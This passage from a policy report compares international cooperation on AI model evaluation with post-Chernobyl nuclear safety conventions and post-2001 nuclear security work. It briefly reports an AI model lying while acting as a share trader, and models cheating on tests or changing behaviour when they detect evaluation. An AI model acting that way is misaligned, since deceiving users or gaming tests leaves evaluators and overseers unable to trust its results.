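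In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* makes recommendations to which few evaluators would object, such as deciding what a test is for before running it, describing methods well enough for others to repeat them, and considering how a model behaves in different languages.

The five questions that they left open are more revealing. One was whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. A group of safety institutes would be unlikely to leave that question open, although some at the meeting correctly pointed out that some evaluations, such as tests of general knowledge, don't measure risk.

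The Network's first guide followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul alongside another research conference. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which a computer marks the answers. Much of the advice is about how evaluators can fool themselves. For instance, someone who keeps rewording the instructions until a model does well may only have found the wording that suits those questions. The members therefore recommend setting aside a few questions for first experiments, using 70% to 80% to adjust the test, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% hidden until the final run.

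The members gave the guide a narrow scope. They left out three of the four kinds of test that the British institute described in 2024: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much it helps a person do harm, and tests of agents. They also left out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as Apollo's experiment in which a model acting as a share trader lied. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results either, although this was one of the tasks in the 2024 mission statement.

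That supports the idea of a retreat, but less strongly than it first appears. Automated tests require few resources and are likely to be the first that a new evaluator runs, so they are a sensible subject for a first guide. The members say they may cover the other kinds later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) puts agents next on the agenda. The guide also covers two problems related to the old concern with loss of control. Models sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, and sometimes change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested.

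Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI product, not just the model inside it. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first what decision their results would change. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or working methods for defeating safeguards. The IAEA's expert groups give similar advice on balancing openness and confidentiality.

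| Date | Activity | American part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Launch in San Francisco, first joint test | Chair of the Network, one of three leaders of the test |
| February 2025 | Second joint test | Not listed |
| July 2025 | Meeting in Vancouver | Represented |
| July 2025 | Third joint test | Not listed |
| December 2025 | Meeting in San Diego, new name | Host |
| February 2026 | Points of agreement | Contributor |
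| July 2026 | Meeting in Seoul, first guide | Listed as a member; American draft used as a model |

American staff were still taking part in early 2026, and they have influenced the methods considerably. The guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that was open for comment until the end of March 2026, and refers readers to a joint paper by CAISI and the British institute on analysing test records. It is less certain that Americans went to Seoul, because the British account lists the member countries but not who attended. By then CAISI had been told to stop publishing its own assessments of models, and its director was about to leave or had just left.

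Cooperation continued after the renaming, and all ten members stayed, but the kind of work changed. All three joint tests took place before San Diego, and the members have mainly produced written advice since. This may just be because people usually write a guide after they have gained some experience. A fourth joint test with American participants would be good evidence that the Network is as ambitious as before.

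The Network also had no visible part in resolving the most serious dispute between two of its members, over the American request in September 2026 that companies withhold new models from the British institute. Narayan settled it by lobbying Washington. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Network's members have agreed on how to test models, but none of their agreements gives a member the right to receive models for testing.

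### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Summit hosts dropped the word "safety" before governments renamed their institutes. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Six months later, the hosts called the next meeting the AI Seoul Summit. Its content stayed much the same, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that the Seoul declaration mostly repeated what governments had promised at Bletchley.

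In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the signatories support creating safety institutes and promise to encourage networks among them. This practical support was Seoul's main addition. However, only ten countries and the EU signed, a much smaller group than at Bletchley, and China was not among them. The same group also signed the Seoul statement on safety science.

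France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’* reports that about 60 states, including France, Germany, India and China, approved a joint declaration. They committed to AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy, so safety remained one aim among several. The United States and Britain, which had founded the first two safety institutes, refused to sign.

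The Cronicaweb article appears to be a translation of an English newspaper report, and some of its details may be inaccurate. It also obscures the British renaming, because it translates both the old and new names as "Instituto de Seguridad de la Inteligencia Artificial".

The American vice president, J. D. Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against "excessive" regulation, and said that the United States would build AI systems free of ideological bias. People briefed on the American decision not to sign the declaration gave a different explanation. They said that the text did not distinguish clearly between the use of AI by democratic and by authoritarian governments, and noted that China had signed it. The Biden administration, however, had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China fifteen months earlier.

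That is stronger evidence of rivalry harming cooperation than anything in the renamings, although it comes second-hand from anonymous sources. Vance's own objection had little to do with security, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have refused to sign even if China had not attended.

Britain's motives were probably more diplomatic. Officials described its recent AI decisions, including Kyle's renaming of the institute that same week, as part of a wider strategy as Trump was starting a trade war with China and the EU. Some thought siding with Washington on AI might spare Britain in other areas. Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to the United States, wanted the two countries to work together to stay ahead of China in technology. Critics replied that Britain was overestimating what it could offer the Americans and cutting itself off from its European allies on regulation.

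Britain's refusal did little visible damage to the institutes' work. French, British, American and EU representatives met in Vancouver five months later, and France contributed tasks to the third joint test. Officials can evidently keep comparing test methods while their leaders disagree about a declaration. Turning that technical cooperation into political agreement may be harder, because technical staff can't agree on behalf of their governments to delay a model or to let foreigners inspect it.

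India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its title shifted the emphasis again, this time to what AI does for people and economies. The Network's members planned to meet there to try out their methods on real uses of AI and settle their next priorities. NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in those discussions. The institutes, which had begun as the main result of a summit on safety, were now a peripheral technical group at a much larger event.

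### The next summit

Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. President Guy Parmelin announced the plan in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit and has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of carrying out its plans (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Gianotti used to run CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund jointly.

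NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives two priorities for the summit: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss have therefore brought safety back as part of one of the two priorities, though not into the summit's title. They also want stable procedures for international dialogue, which would be useful because the summits' theme has so far changed with the host.

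The Geneva summit will compete with the G20. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Burnham's plan for common principles on frontier AI will be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency that year. The G20 includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, so it is a better place than the Network to seek commitments from them if Trump drops his opposition to such rules.

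The United Nations offers a third route. All 193 member states backed the creation of a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 researchers published their first assessment on 1 July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the summits and proposes connecting its work to the panel's. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, which promotes this kind of cooperation, so her support is to be expected. One practical advantage she doesn't mention is that the Network could discuss its methods with Chinese scientists through the panel without its ten members first having to agree on whether to admit China.

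## Reactor safety after Chernobyl: from state secret to international review

The Network still has no Chinese member. In reactor safety, however, the United States, Russia and China belong to the same conventions, and other governments can send them written questions about their nuclear power plants. Governments drew up these conventions after the Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet government at first kept secret.

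### The silence

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine ran out of control and exploded during an electrical test. In a statement carried by LB.ua's *МЗС України* (2026), Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the world did not know about the accident for at least two days, and that the authorities kept their own citizens uninformed for weeks. On 1 May they made thousands of people in Kyiv march in the usual holiday parade. Nobody seriously disputes the delay, though the ministry was writing during a war with Russia and used it to accuse Moscow of lying today.

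Some of the early silence came from ignorance. Valery Legasov, the Soviet scientist who later explained the accident to foreign experts, said that Moscow was first told that the operators had the reactor under control, though it had already been destroyed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* reports that Moscow understood the scale of the disaster only after a government team reached the site. Ignorance might explain the silence on the first day, but not why the May Day parade went ahead.

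The accident also spread radiation over much of Europe (*Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident*, Physics Today, 1986), so other governments could measure fallout that Moscow had not told them about.

On 9 May Hans Blix, director general of the IAEA, visited Moscow, and the Soviet government said it was willing to give the agency information. Twelve days later the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of safety experts, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

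### Five days in Vienna

The experts met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Won't Scrap Atomic Energy Plans* reported 500 experts from more than 50 countries and a Soviet delegation of 28 led by Legasov. Gittus (1986), a British participant, wrote in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that the audience filled two rooms, one linked by closed-circuit television, and that many TV crews came for the first speech.

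Foreign engineers knew little about the reactor. The Soviet Union exported its other main type but not the RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. Analysts abroad had spent the summer guessing at the causes from incomplete published data. The delegation handed over a long technical report, reconstructed the accident almost second by second and took written questions. It estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, with an uncertainty of 50% either way, and reported that 203 people had suffered acute radiation sickness.

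Legasov also admitted design faults. If too much of the cooling water boiled, the reactor's power could rise very quickly, and the designers had not built in protection against such an unlikely series of operator mistakes. But he presented those mistakes as the main cause of the accident, saying the staff had repeatedly broken rules, withdrawn almost all the control rods and switched off important safety systems.

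The Soviet presentations impressed the foreigners. British diplomats in Vienna reported "serious and well-prepared presentations by the Soviet experts" in a telegram listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017), and the IAEA's report called the presentation "frank and open". Legasov was pleased to have met with "solidarity, rather than criticism".

Both sides had practical reasons for this solidarity. The Soviet Union needed electricity and planned to keep building nuclear plants, while the Western industry had to convince a frightened public that its own reactors were safe. An account that blamed both reckless operators and a peculiar Soviet design suited them both. An article in Nuclear Engineering International describes how Western spokesmen stressed the differences between the RBMK and their own reactors and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. On the last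 day, Legasov declared that "a similar accident is not possible anywhere in the world", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*, although he advised everyone to check their systems again.

### What the delegation left out

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote its report on the accident in the week after the meeting, with help from several Soviet experts. The panel accepted their explanation as plausible, did not work out alternatives, and warned that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly were right in every detail.

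The panel's first account was wrong on an important point. The Soviet delegation had left out a fault in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. In November 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the panel published a revised account, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident*, usually known as INSAG-7.

Most of the rods in an RBMK had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water, and the reaction in the lower part of the core briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown with nearly all the rods withdrawn could therefore start with a surge of power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all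 the way in.

Engineers had discovered this at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. According to INSAG-7, the panel's first report would "certainly" have been different if the Soviet side in Vienna had revealed the features of the rods.

| Point | Account of 1986 | Account of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
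| Emergency shutdown | Too slow, because the rods were too far out | Probably made the surge worse, because of the rods' design |
| Running at very low power | Against the rules | No such rule existed |
| Emergency cooling switched off | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which he had given |
| Automatic stop linked to the turbines switched off | Would have saved the reactor | Normal at low power; the stop might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
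| Too few rods left in the core | Against the rules | Against the rules, and more dangerous than the operators knew |

It is unclear who in the delegation knew about the rods. *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station*, a summary of the Soviet report, lists the Kurchatov Institute, where Legasov worked, and the Power Engineering Research and Development Institute among the organisations that supplied the material. Both had helped create the reactor, so they had an interest in a report that blamed the operators.

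The lack of openness had harmed Soviet operators before it affected other countries. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had an accident that some experts regard as a forerunner of Chernobyl. The Chernobyl staff did not know the cause of the Leningrad accident because Soviet plants did not share such information properly.

The Soviet delegation did not tell the Vienna meeting the whole truth, but it released enough data to help outsiders notice the omission. A shorter and vaguer report might have kept the secret for longer. In late 1986 some analysts put the data into their own models and found it hard to reproduce the power surge that the delegation had described. They looked for a missing cause, and some Western analysts suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, and two Soviet committees later re-examined the accident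 and supplied much of the evidence for INSAG-7.

By then the Soviet press had also become more open. Legasov took his own life in April 1988, and weeks later the Communist Party's newspaper *Pravda* printed extracts from his memoirs about the accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions*.

INSAG-7 isn't definitive either. The panel still thought that the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong condition for it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed parts of the new account in Nuclear Engineering International, though he had his own reputation to defend. When the panel lists the improvements to the remaining RBMK reactors, it writes that it "has been told" of them, so even in 1992 it relied on what the reactors' owners chose to report.

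### A duty to warn the neighbours

The IAEA had drafted rules on warning and assistance before Legasov spoke. Its General Conference adopted two conventions at a special session from 24 to 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident came into force a month later, since it needed the consent of only three states.

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents that release radioactive material, or probably will, if the material may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. Article 2 requires the state concerned to notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" of what has happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send them any information it has that could help them limit the harm. Article 5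 lists the details to provide, such as the composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the steps taken to protect people.

A government can supply nearly all of this information without explaining how its reactor works, which must have made the duty easier to accept. It has to report the cause of an accident only as far as the cause affects the radioactive material crossing the border. If the convention had existed in April 1986, the Soviet Union could probably have complied with it without mentioning the control rods.

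Critics saw other weaknesses before the conference had finished. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the draft didn't define "forthwith" or "safety significance", and it let the notifying country demand that information be kept from the public. The vagueness is a problem because the government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it matters abroad, and an embarrassed government may well decide that it doesn't. The confidentiality clause is less serious than it sounds. It applies only to the details that follow the first notice, and the IAEA must pass that notice on at once to all the parties and to its own member states.

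The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. Under Article 11, a state can take a dispute that remains unresolved after a year to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of this provision. Bulgaria opted out on the day it signed, according to declarations circulated by the IAEA, and Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

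Under Article 8, a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system. With its own detectors, the country would depend less on its neighbour's honesty.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran. Few nuclear agreements include all these states.

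The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986), which opened for signature on the same day, deals with help after an accident. Because it also covers radiological emergencies, it can be useful to countries without nuclear reactors. In 1986 the Soviet Union had accepted some foreign offers of help and declined others, without any agreed procedure. Each government now names an office to send and receive warnings, and according to the IAEA these offices meet every two years.

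Governments also practise for accidents. JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* describes an exercise in which teams from Bulgaria, Canada, France, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States worked together on tasks such as measuring radiation from the air and on the ground. An exercise is good evidence that the telephones work and the teams know what to do. But because nobody in an exercise has anything to hide, it is poor evidence of whether a government would report a real accident it wanted to keep secret.

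### Reporting before anything goes wrong

Both 1986 conventions apply once an accident or emergency occurs. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 24 October 1996, is meant to prevent accidents. Берило (2026) reports in *Авария на ЧАЭС стала переломным моментом для мировой ядерной безопасности* that the IAEA regards the convention as one of the lasting results of Chernobyl, along with more independent regulators and better reactor designs.

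The Convention on Nuclear Safety works by peer review. About every three years, each party writes a report on how it keeps its nuclear power plants safe. The other parties read it and send written questions. They then meet in Vienna for two weeks, in groups that mix countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. Each group agrees on a review of every member, with praise, "challenges" and suggestions. In its next report, the country should explain what it has done about the challenges and suggestions.

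The convention doesn't allow parties to inspect one another's plants or punish a country for running a dangerous one. A government may invite an IAEA team to examine a plant but doesn't have to. Operators also send teams to review one another's plants through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, and keep the results confidential.

Article 27 of the convention also lets a state withhold information about national security, trade secrets or the physical protection of its plants, and it keeps the discussions at the review meetings confidential. The parties therefore share more with one another than with the public. By the time of the latest meeting, in April 2026, only 12 had put their reports on the IAEA's website, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The rest were to follow 90 days later, except any whose government objected.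 Some countries publish their reports at home, so the figure of 12 somewhat understates the openness. The American regulator, the NRC, for instance, issued *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) in May.

National regulators do most of this work and answer to their own governments. INSAG-7 explains why their independence matters. The Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure to produce electricity, and it had approved the RBMK although the design broke many Soviet rules. In 2026 the parties still considered stable funding essential to regulators' independence.

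The IAEA hosts the meetings and provides the staff. It had little money for safety in 1986. According to UK government papers written after the Vienna meeting, the agency wanted to add $2 million to its $6 million safety budget and create about 15 professional posts. That was a large increase for the department but tiny compared with the cost of the accident. However, the system doesn't need a large central staff, because each country writes its own report.

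### The military side stayed closed

Governments made these agreements possible by leaving most military activities out of them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil nuclear power plants on land, so a state doesn't have to report on submarine reactors, weapons factories or floating power plants. In 2026 the parties agreed to discuss which new types of reactor the convention's definition of a nuclear installation should take into account.

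The Early Notification Convention has a different scope. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes a reactor on a warship, but it doesn't list nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of accidents that the convention doesn't cover, and critics complained in 1986 that this let each government decide whether to disclose weapons accidents. China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed in November that his country would report such accidents "on a voluntary basis" if they might have cross-border effects. This went further than the convention required, although a promise of voluntary reporting is hard to enforce.

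In the terms of securitization theory, the governments desecuritized civil reactors but not nuclear weapons, moving only the reactors out of the politics of threat and into technical work. They dealt with the protection of nuclear plants and material against theft and sabotage mostly through separate agreements. The IAEA's definition of safety suited this division because it concerns accidents, which can be discussed without naming an enemy. A Soviet engineer could explain a fault in a power station to an American engineer without either government having to discuss the purpose of its missiles.

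Nuclear technology has no clear line between civil and military uses. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states draw such lines through political, legal and technical negotiation. They had begun long before Chernobyl. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, which led to the IAEA, was partly an attempt to shift public attention from military to peaceful uses of nuclear technology. By 1986 civil nuclear technology already had an international agency, with the Soviet Union as a member, and governments could give it new tasks within months.

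Röhrlich also points out that in nuclear non-proliferation, states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The same seems true of reactor safety. A convention with compulsory inspections and no military exception would have been stronger on paper, but it is hard to imagine either superpower signing it in 1986.

### Forty years later

By April 2026 the Convention on Nuclear Safety had 98 parties, including Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Among the countries that the OECD agency lists as having a working nuclear power plant, only Iran had not joined, although it belongs to the Early Notification Convention.

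The parties had sent one another 5,481 written questions before the meeting, and all but 79 were answered, a good record for a system without penalties. Attendance and reporting were worse, as 11 parties stayed away, 13 sent no report and 11 sent theirs late. None of the 13, which include Benin and Mali, runs a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports do little harm to reactor safety. China's late report matters more, because China has many reactors and the other parties had less time to study its account of them. The parties noted at the meeting that a relatively high number of them had only partly met their obligations, as presidents of earlier meetings had also found, but they could only encourage those parties to do better.

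The reviewers were kind to one another. They found 229 things to praise, named 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. According to the summary, the discussions were "lively and frank", though different groups judged by different standards. Outsiders can't check how lively or frank the discussions were, because they are confidential.

The war in Ukraine was a harder test. Russian forces hold Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and Russia tried to report on it as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected this. One party, evidently Ukraine, told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation in an armed conflict. The meeting's summary does not name the country and mentions the disagreement over the plant only in a footnote.

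This describes a war evasively, but both countries attended, as did the United States and China. Russian, South Korean and Chinese speakers opened the discussion on how to regulate new technology. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, asked the parties to raise geopolitical disputes elsewhere and keep to technical matters.

Ukraine's foreign ministry says that a Russian drone damaged the shelter over the ruined Chernobyl reactor in February 2025. It wants the IAEA to change its statute so that members can restrict the rights of an aggressor that violates nuclear safety. The complaint is understandable, since a country that attacks nuclear sites can currently still judge other countries' safety. But if the restrictions drove Russia out of the international review, its neighbours would lose one of their few regular chances to question it about its reactors.

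## Nuclear security after 2001: cooperation under a security name

Governments also cooperate to protect nuclear plants and material from theft and sabotage, and they call this work security. If the word discouraged cooperation, fewer states should have joined this work than joined work on reactor safety, or the cooperation should have broken down sooner. We can compare the two fairly closely because many of the same governments take part in both, often through the same agency.

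### A plan, a fund and a treaty

The IAEA had offered states occasional training in guarding nuclear material since the early 1970s. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, its board approved a first comprehensive plan against nuclear terrorism and created a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund to help pay for it, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Plan*. The plan covered eight areas, including guarding nuclear sites, detecting smugglers, keeping accurate records of nuclear material and securing other radioactive sources, according to *Excerpts from the Introductory Statement* by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general.

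The IAEA (2002) announced that ElBaradei wanted $12 million a year for the programme and another $20 million a year for urgent upgrades and equipment. That was far more than the $2 million the agency had hoped to add for safety after Chernobyl. Inflation explains part of the difference, but security also costs more because it requires buying equipment.

Contributions to the fund are voluntary, so donors can stop paying. According to the Stimson Center, Rafael Grossi, the current director general, has warned of the risk of relying on voluntary contributions for such critical work. The IAEA reported that ElBaradei assured the board that the plan would not "diminish the primary responsibility of the State on all matters of security". The agency could help a government that asked, but it had no power to inspect that government's guards and fences.

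The main nuclear security treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, had been in force since 1987 but required states to protect civil nuclear material only during international transit. In 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that extended the treaty to material in use, storage and transport within a country (Davenport 2022, *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty*), and to nuclear facilities. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC 2016) adds that the amendment creates new offences and provides for faster cooperation to recover stolen material.

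The amendment took effect on 8 May 2016, eleven years after its adoption. Two-thirds of the parties had to consent, which by then meant 102 of 152 (IAEA, 2016), whereas the convention on early notification of accidents had needed only three states. The long wait is therefore poor evidence that governments disliked security treaties. By March 2022 the amended convention had 129 parties, more than the Convention on Nuclear Safety has today.

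### Four summits

Barack Obama promised in Prague in April 2009 to lead an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Nuclear Security Summits followed in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. *Improving Nuclear Security* (2021) credits the summits with getting heads of government to take up a subject that experts had previously handled.

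The summits covered only civil material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The safety convention similarly leaves out military reactors, but the summits' omission of military material is more serious, because a thief who wants a bomb can use material from either a weapons programme or a civil laboratory.

Each summit ended with a non-binding communiqué that all participants could accept. Governments also made individual pledges, known as "house gifts", such as returning weapons-usable material to the country that had supplied it. From 2012, smaller groups of governments made joint pledges, or "gift baskets" (Arms Control Association, *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, 2016). Governments could therefore go further than the communiqué without persuading the most reluctant participant.

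The White House (2016) counted more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and reported that governments had carried out over three-quarters of them. A later study, summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, found more than 935 actions by 53 states between 2010 and 2016. These numbers are impressive for a voluntary process, but in them a training course counts as much as the removal of enough uranium for a bomb. Governments also chose their own pledges, and some probably promised what they already intended to do.

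### What other states get to see

| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Amended convention on physical protection | Nuclear Security Summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 98 parties in 2026 | 129 parties in 2022 | More than 50 leaders |
| Meetings | About every three years | One required, others if a majority asks | Four, ending in 2016 |
| What others examine | A report from each country | Whether the treaty is still adequate | Each country's own pledges |
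| What the public sees | A summary, and national reports unless the country objects | An outcome document | Communiqués and pledges |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |

The parties to the amended convention held the required meeting in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. Of the 129 parties, 106 took part, and Iran and South Africa were among the states that sent observers. According to the IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022), the parties agreed that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". They shared good practices and decided that the amended convention was adequate. Unlike the parties to the safety convention, they did not go through a report from each country.

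An IAEA advisory service lets a government invite foreign experts to examine how it protects nuclear material. At the 2022 conference, the United States said it was requesting such a visit. The parties encouraged one another to use the service and share the good practices the experts find, while keeping the information confidential where appropriate.

Eleven non-governmental organisations attended the national statements at the security conference and had a session of their own, but they could not attend the detailed sessions on the treaty's articles. The parties to the safety convention also protect the confidentiality of their country discussions, which was part of the reason they rejected video links for them in 2023. The clearest difference is in the written reports that governments give one another. Roth wrote in *ICYMI* that the amended security convention could help states hold each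 other accountable, but they have little basis for doing so without national reports to question.

### The break of 2014

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, but its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, still attended the opening of the summit in The Hague a few days later, as a photograph published by The World (2015) shows. The worst damage to security cooperation came in December, when Russian officials told an American delegation in Moscow that they were ending most joint work on protecting Russian nuclear material.

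The United States, which had paid for much of this work since the end of the Cold War, lost access to the sites of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015), the break stopped joint upgrades at eight sites that held weapons-usable material. The United States also stopped paying for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports and border crossings. *The Real Nuclear Nightmare When It Comes to U.S.-Russian Ties* adds that American experts could no longer help major Russian sites prevent theft by staff or quickly notice missing material.

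The two countries planned to continue some of their joint work, namely bringing Russian-origin uranium back from third countries, improving security at sites outside Rosatom's control, and exchanging advice on transport. An American official said that Russia would pay for the planned upgrades itself. It may have done so, but American experts could no longer visit Rosatom's sites to check.

In 2016 Vladimir Putin decided that Russia would not attend the last summit. That autumn, Russia suspended an agreement on the disposal of weapons plutonium and ended two others, on research reactors and nuclear energy research (Hecker 2016). The energy research agreement was not mainly about security, so Russia was cutting its nuclear ties with the United States more broadly.

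Russia stayed involved in nuclear security, however. In 2006 Putin and George W. Bush founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership under American and Russian chairs that now has 90 members. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* records that both countries agreed in June 2015 to chair it for another four years. On 24 March 2016, one week before the summit that Russia skipped, the two countries and seven others issued a joint statement on the initiative's progress. In 2019 Putin sent its members a message of support despite what he called a difficult global situation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019). Russia's absence from Washington therefore looks more like a rejection of a process led by the American president than a rejection of security cooperation.

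The safety convention continued with no visible interruption. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a German overview, lists review meetings in 2014 and 2017, and Daily Energy Insider reports that 79 countries took part in the 2017 meeting.

### The break of 2022

The security conference in Vienna began less than five weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia, Ukraine and the United States all took part, and the conference adopted its outcome document. Enough parties had also requested another conference for one to be held. But the outcome document doesn't mention the war, even though Russian troops had by then seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

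The Global Initiative had continued after 2014, but this break led it to pause all its official meetings in 2022 "until further notice". Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation*, describe a wider breakdown of the two countries' joint efforts to manage nuclear risks, especially those from Iran and North Korea.

A good deal of safety cooperation stopped as well:

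- Western European regulators did not invite their Russian and Belarusian colleagues to a meeting in early April, according to WENRA (2022), the regulators' association.
- A European network of technical safety organisations suspended cooperation with its Russian member. LB.ua (2022) reports that its Ukrainian member wanted the Russians expelled.
- The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which works on reactor safety among other things, suspended Russia's membership from 11 May (Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022) carried the announcement).
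- Norway froze its money for nuclear safety projects in Russia, and Rosatom then shut it out of them. The two countries had worked together for nearly three decades, writes Nilsen (2022), in *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North*.

In August 2022 Russia blocked agreement at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, trace the dispute to the safety crisis at Zaporizhzhia. Governments can evidently disagree about safety as bitterly as about security.

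The safety convention survived. Its review meeting in March 2023 had the highest participation up to that time, with 81 of 91 parties, including Russia and Ukraine. *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023), from the Czech nuclear regulator SÚJB, reported that the parties had adopted the summary unanimously. SÚJB's head, Dana Drábová, presided over the meeting.

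To get that agreement, they kept the summary vague. It mentions the "armed conflict" in Ukraine but doesn't name the country that attacked. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), a group of governments regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect important discussions. The UK government's *Ukraine* (2023) gives the number of signatories as 41, nearly half the convention's members at the time.

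### How much the name explains

| Arrangement | Subject | Form | After 2014 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Safety | Treaty | Continued | Continued |
| Amended convention on physical protection | Security | Treaty | Took effect in 2016 | First review held |
| Global Initiative | Security | Voluntary partnership | Continued | Paused |
| US–Russian work on nuclear material | Security | Aid between two states | Mostly ended | Little left to end |
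| Norwegian–Russian projects | Safety | Aid between two states | Continued | Ended |
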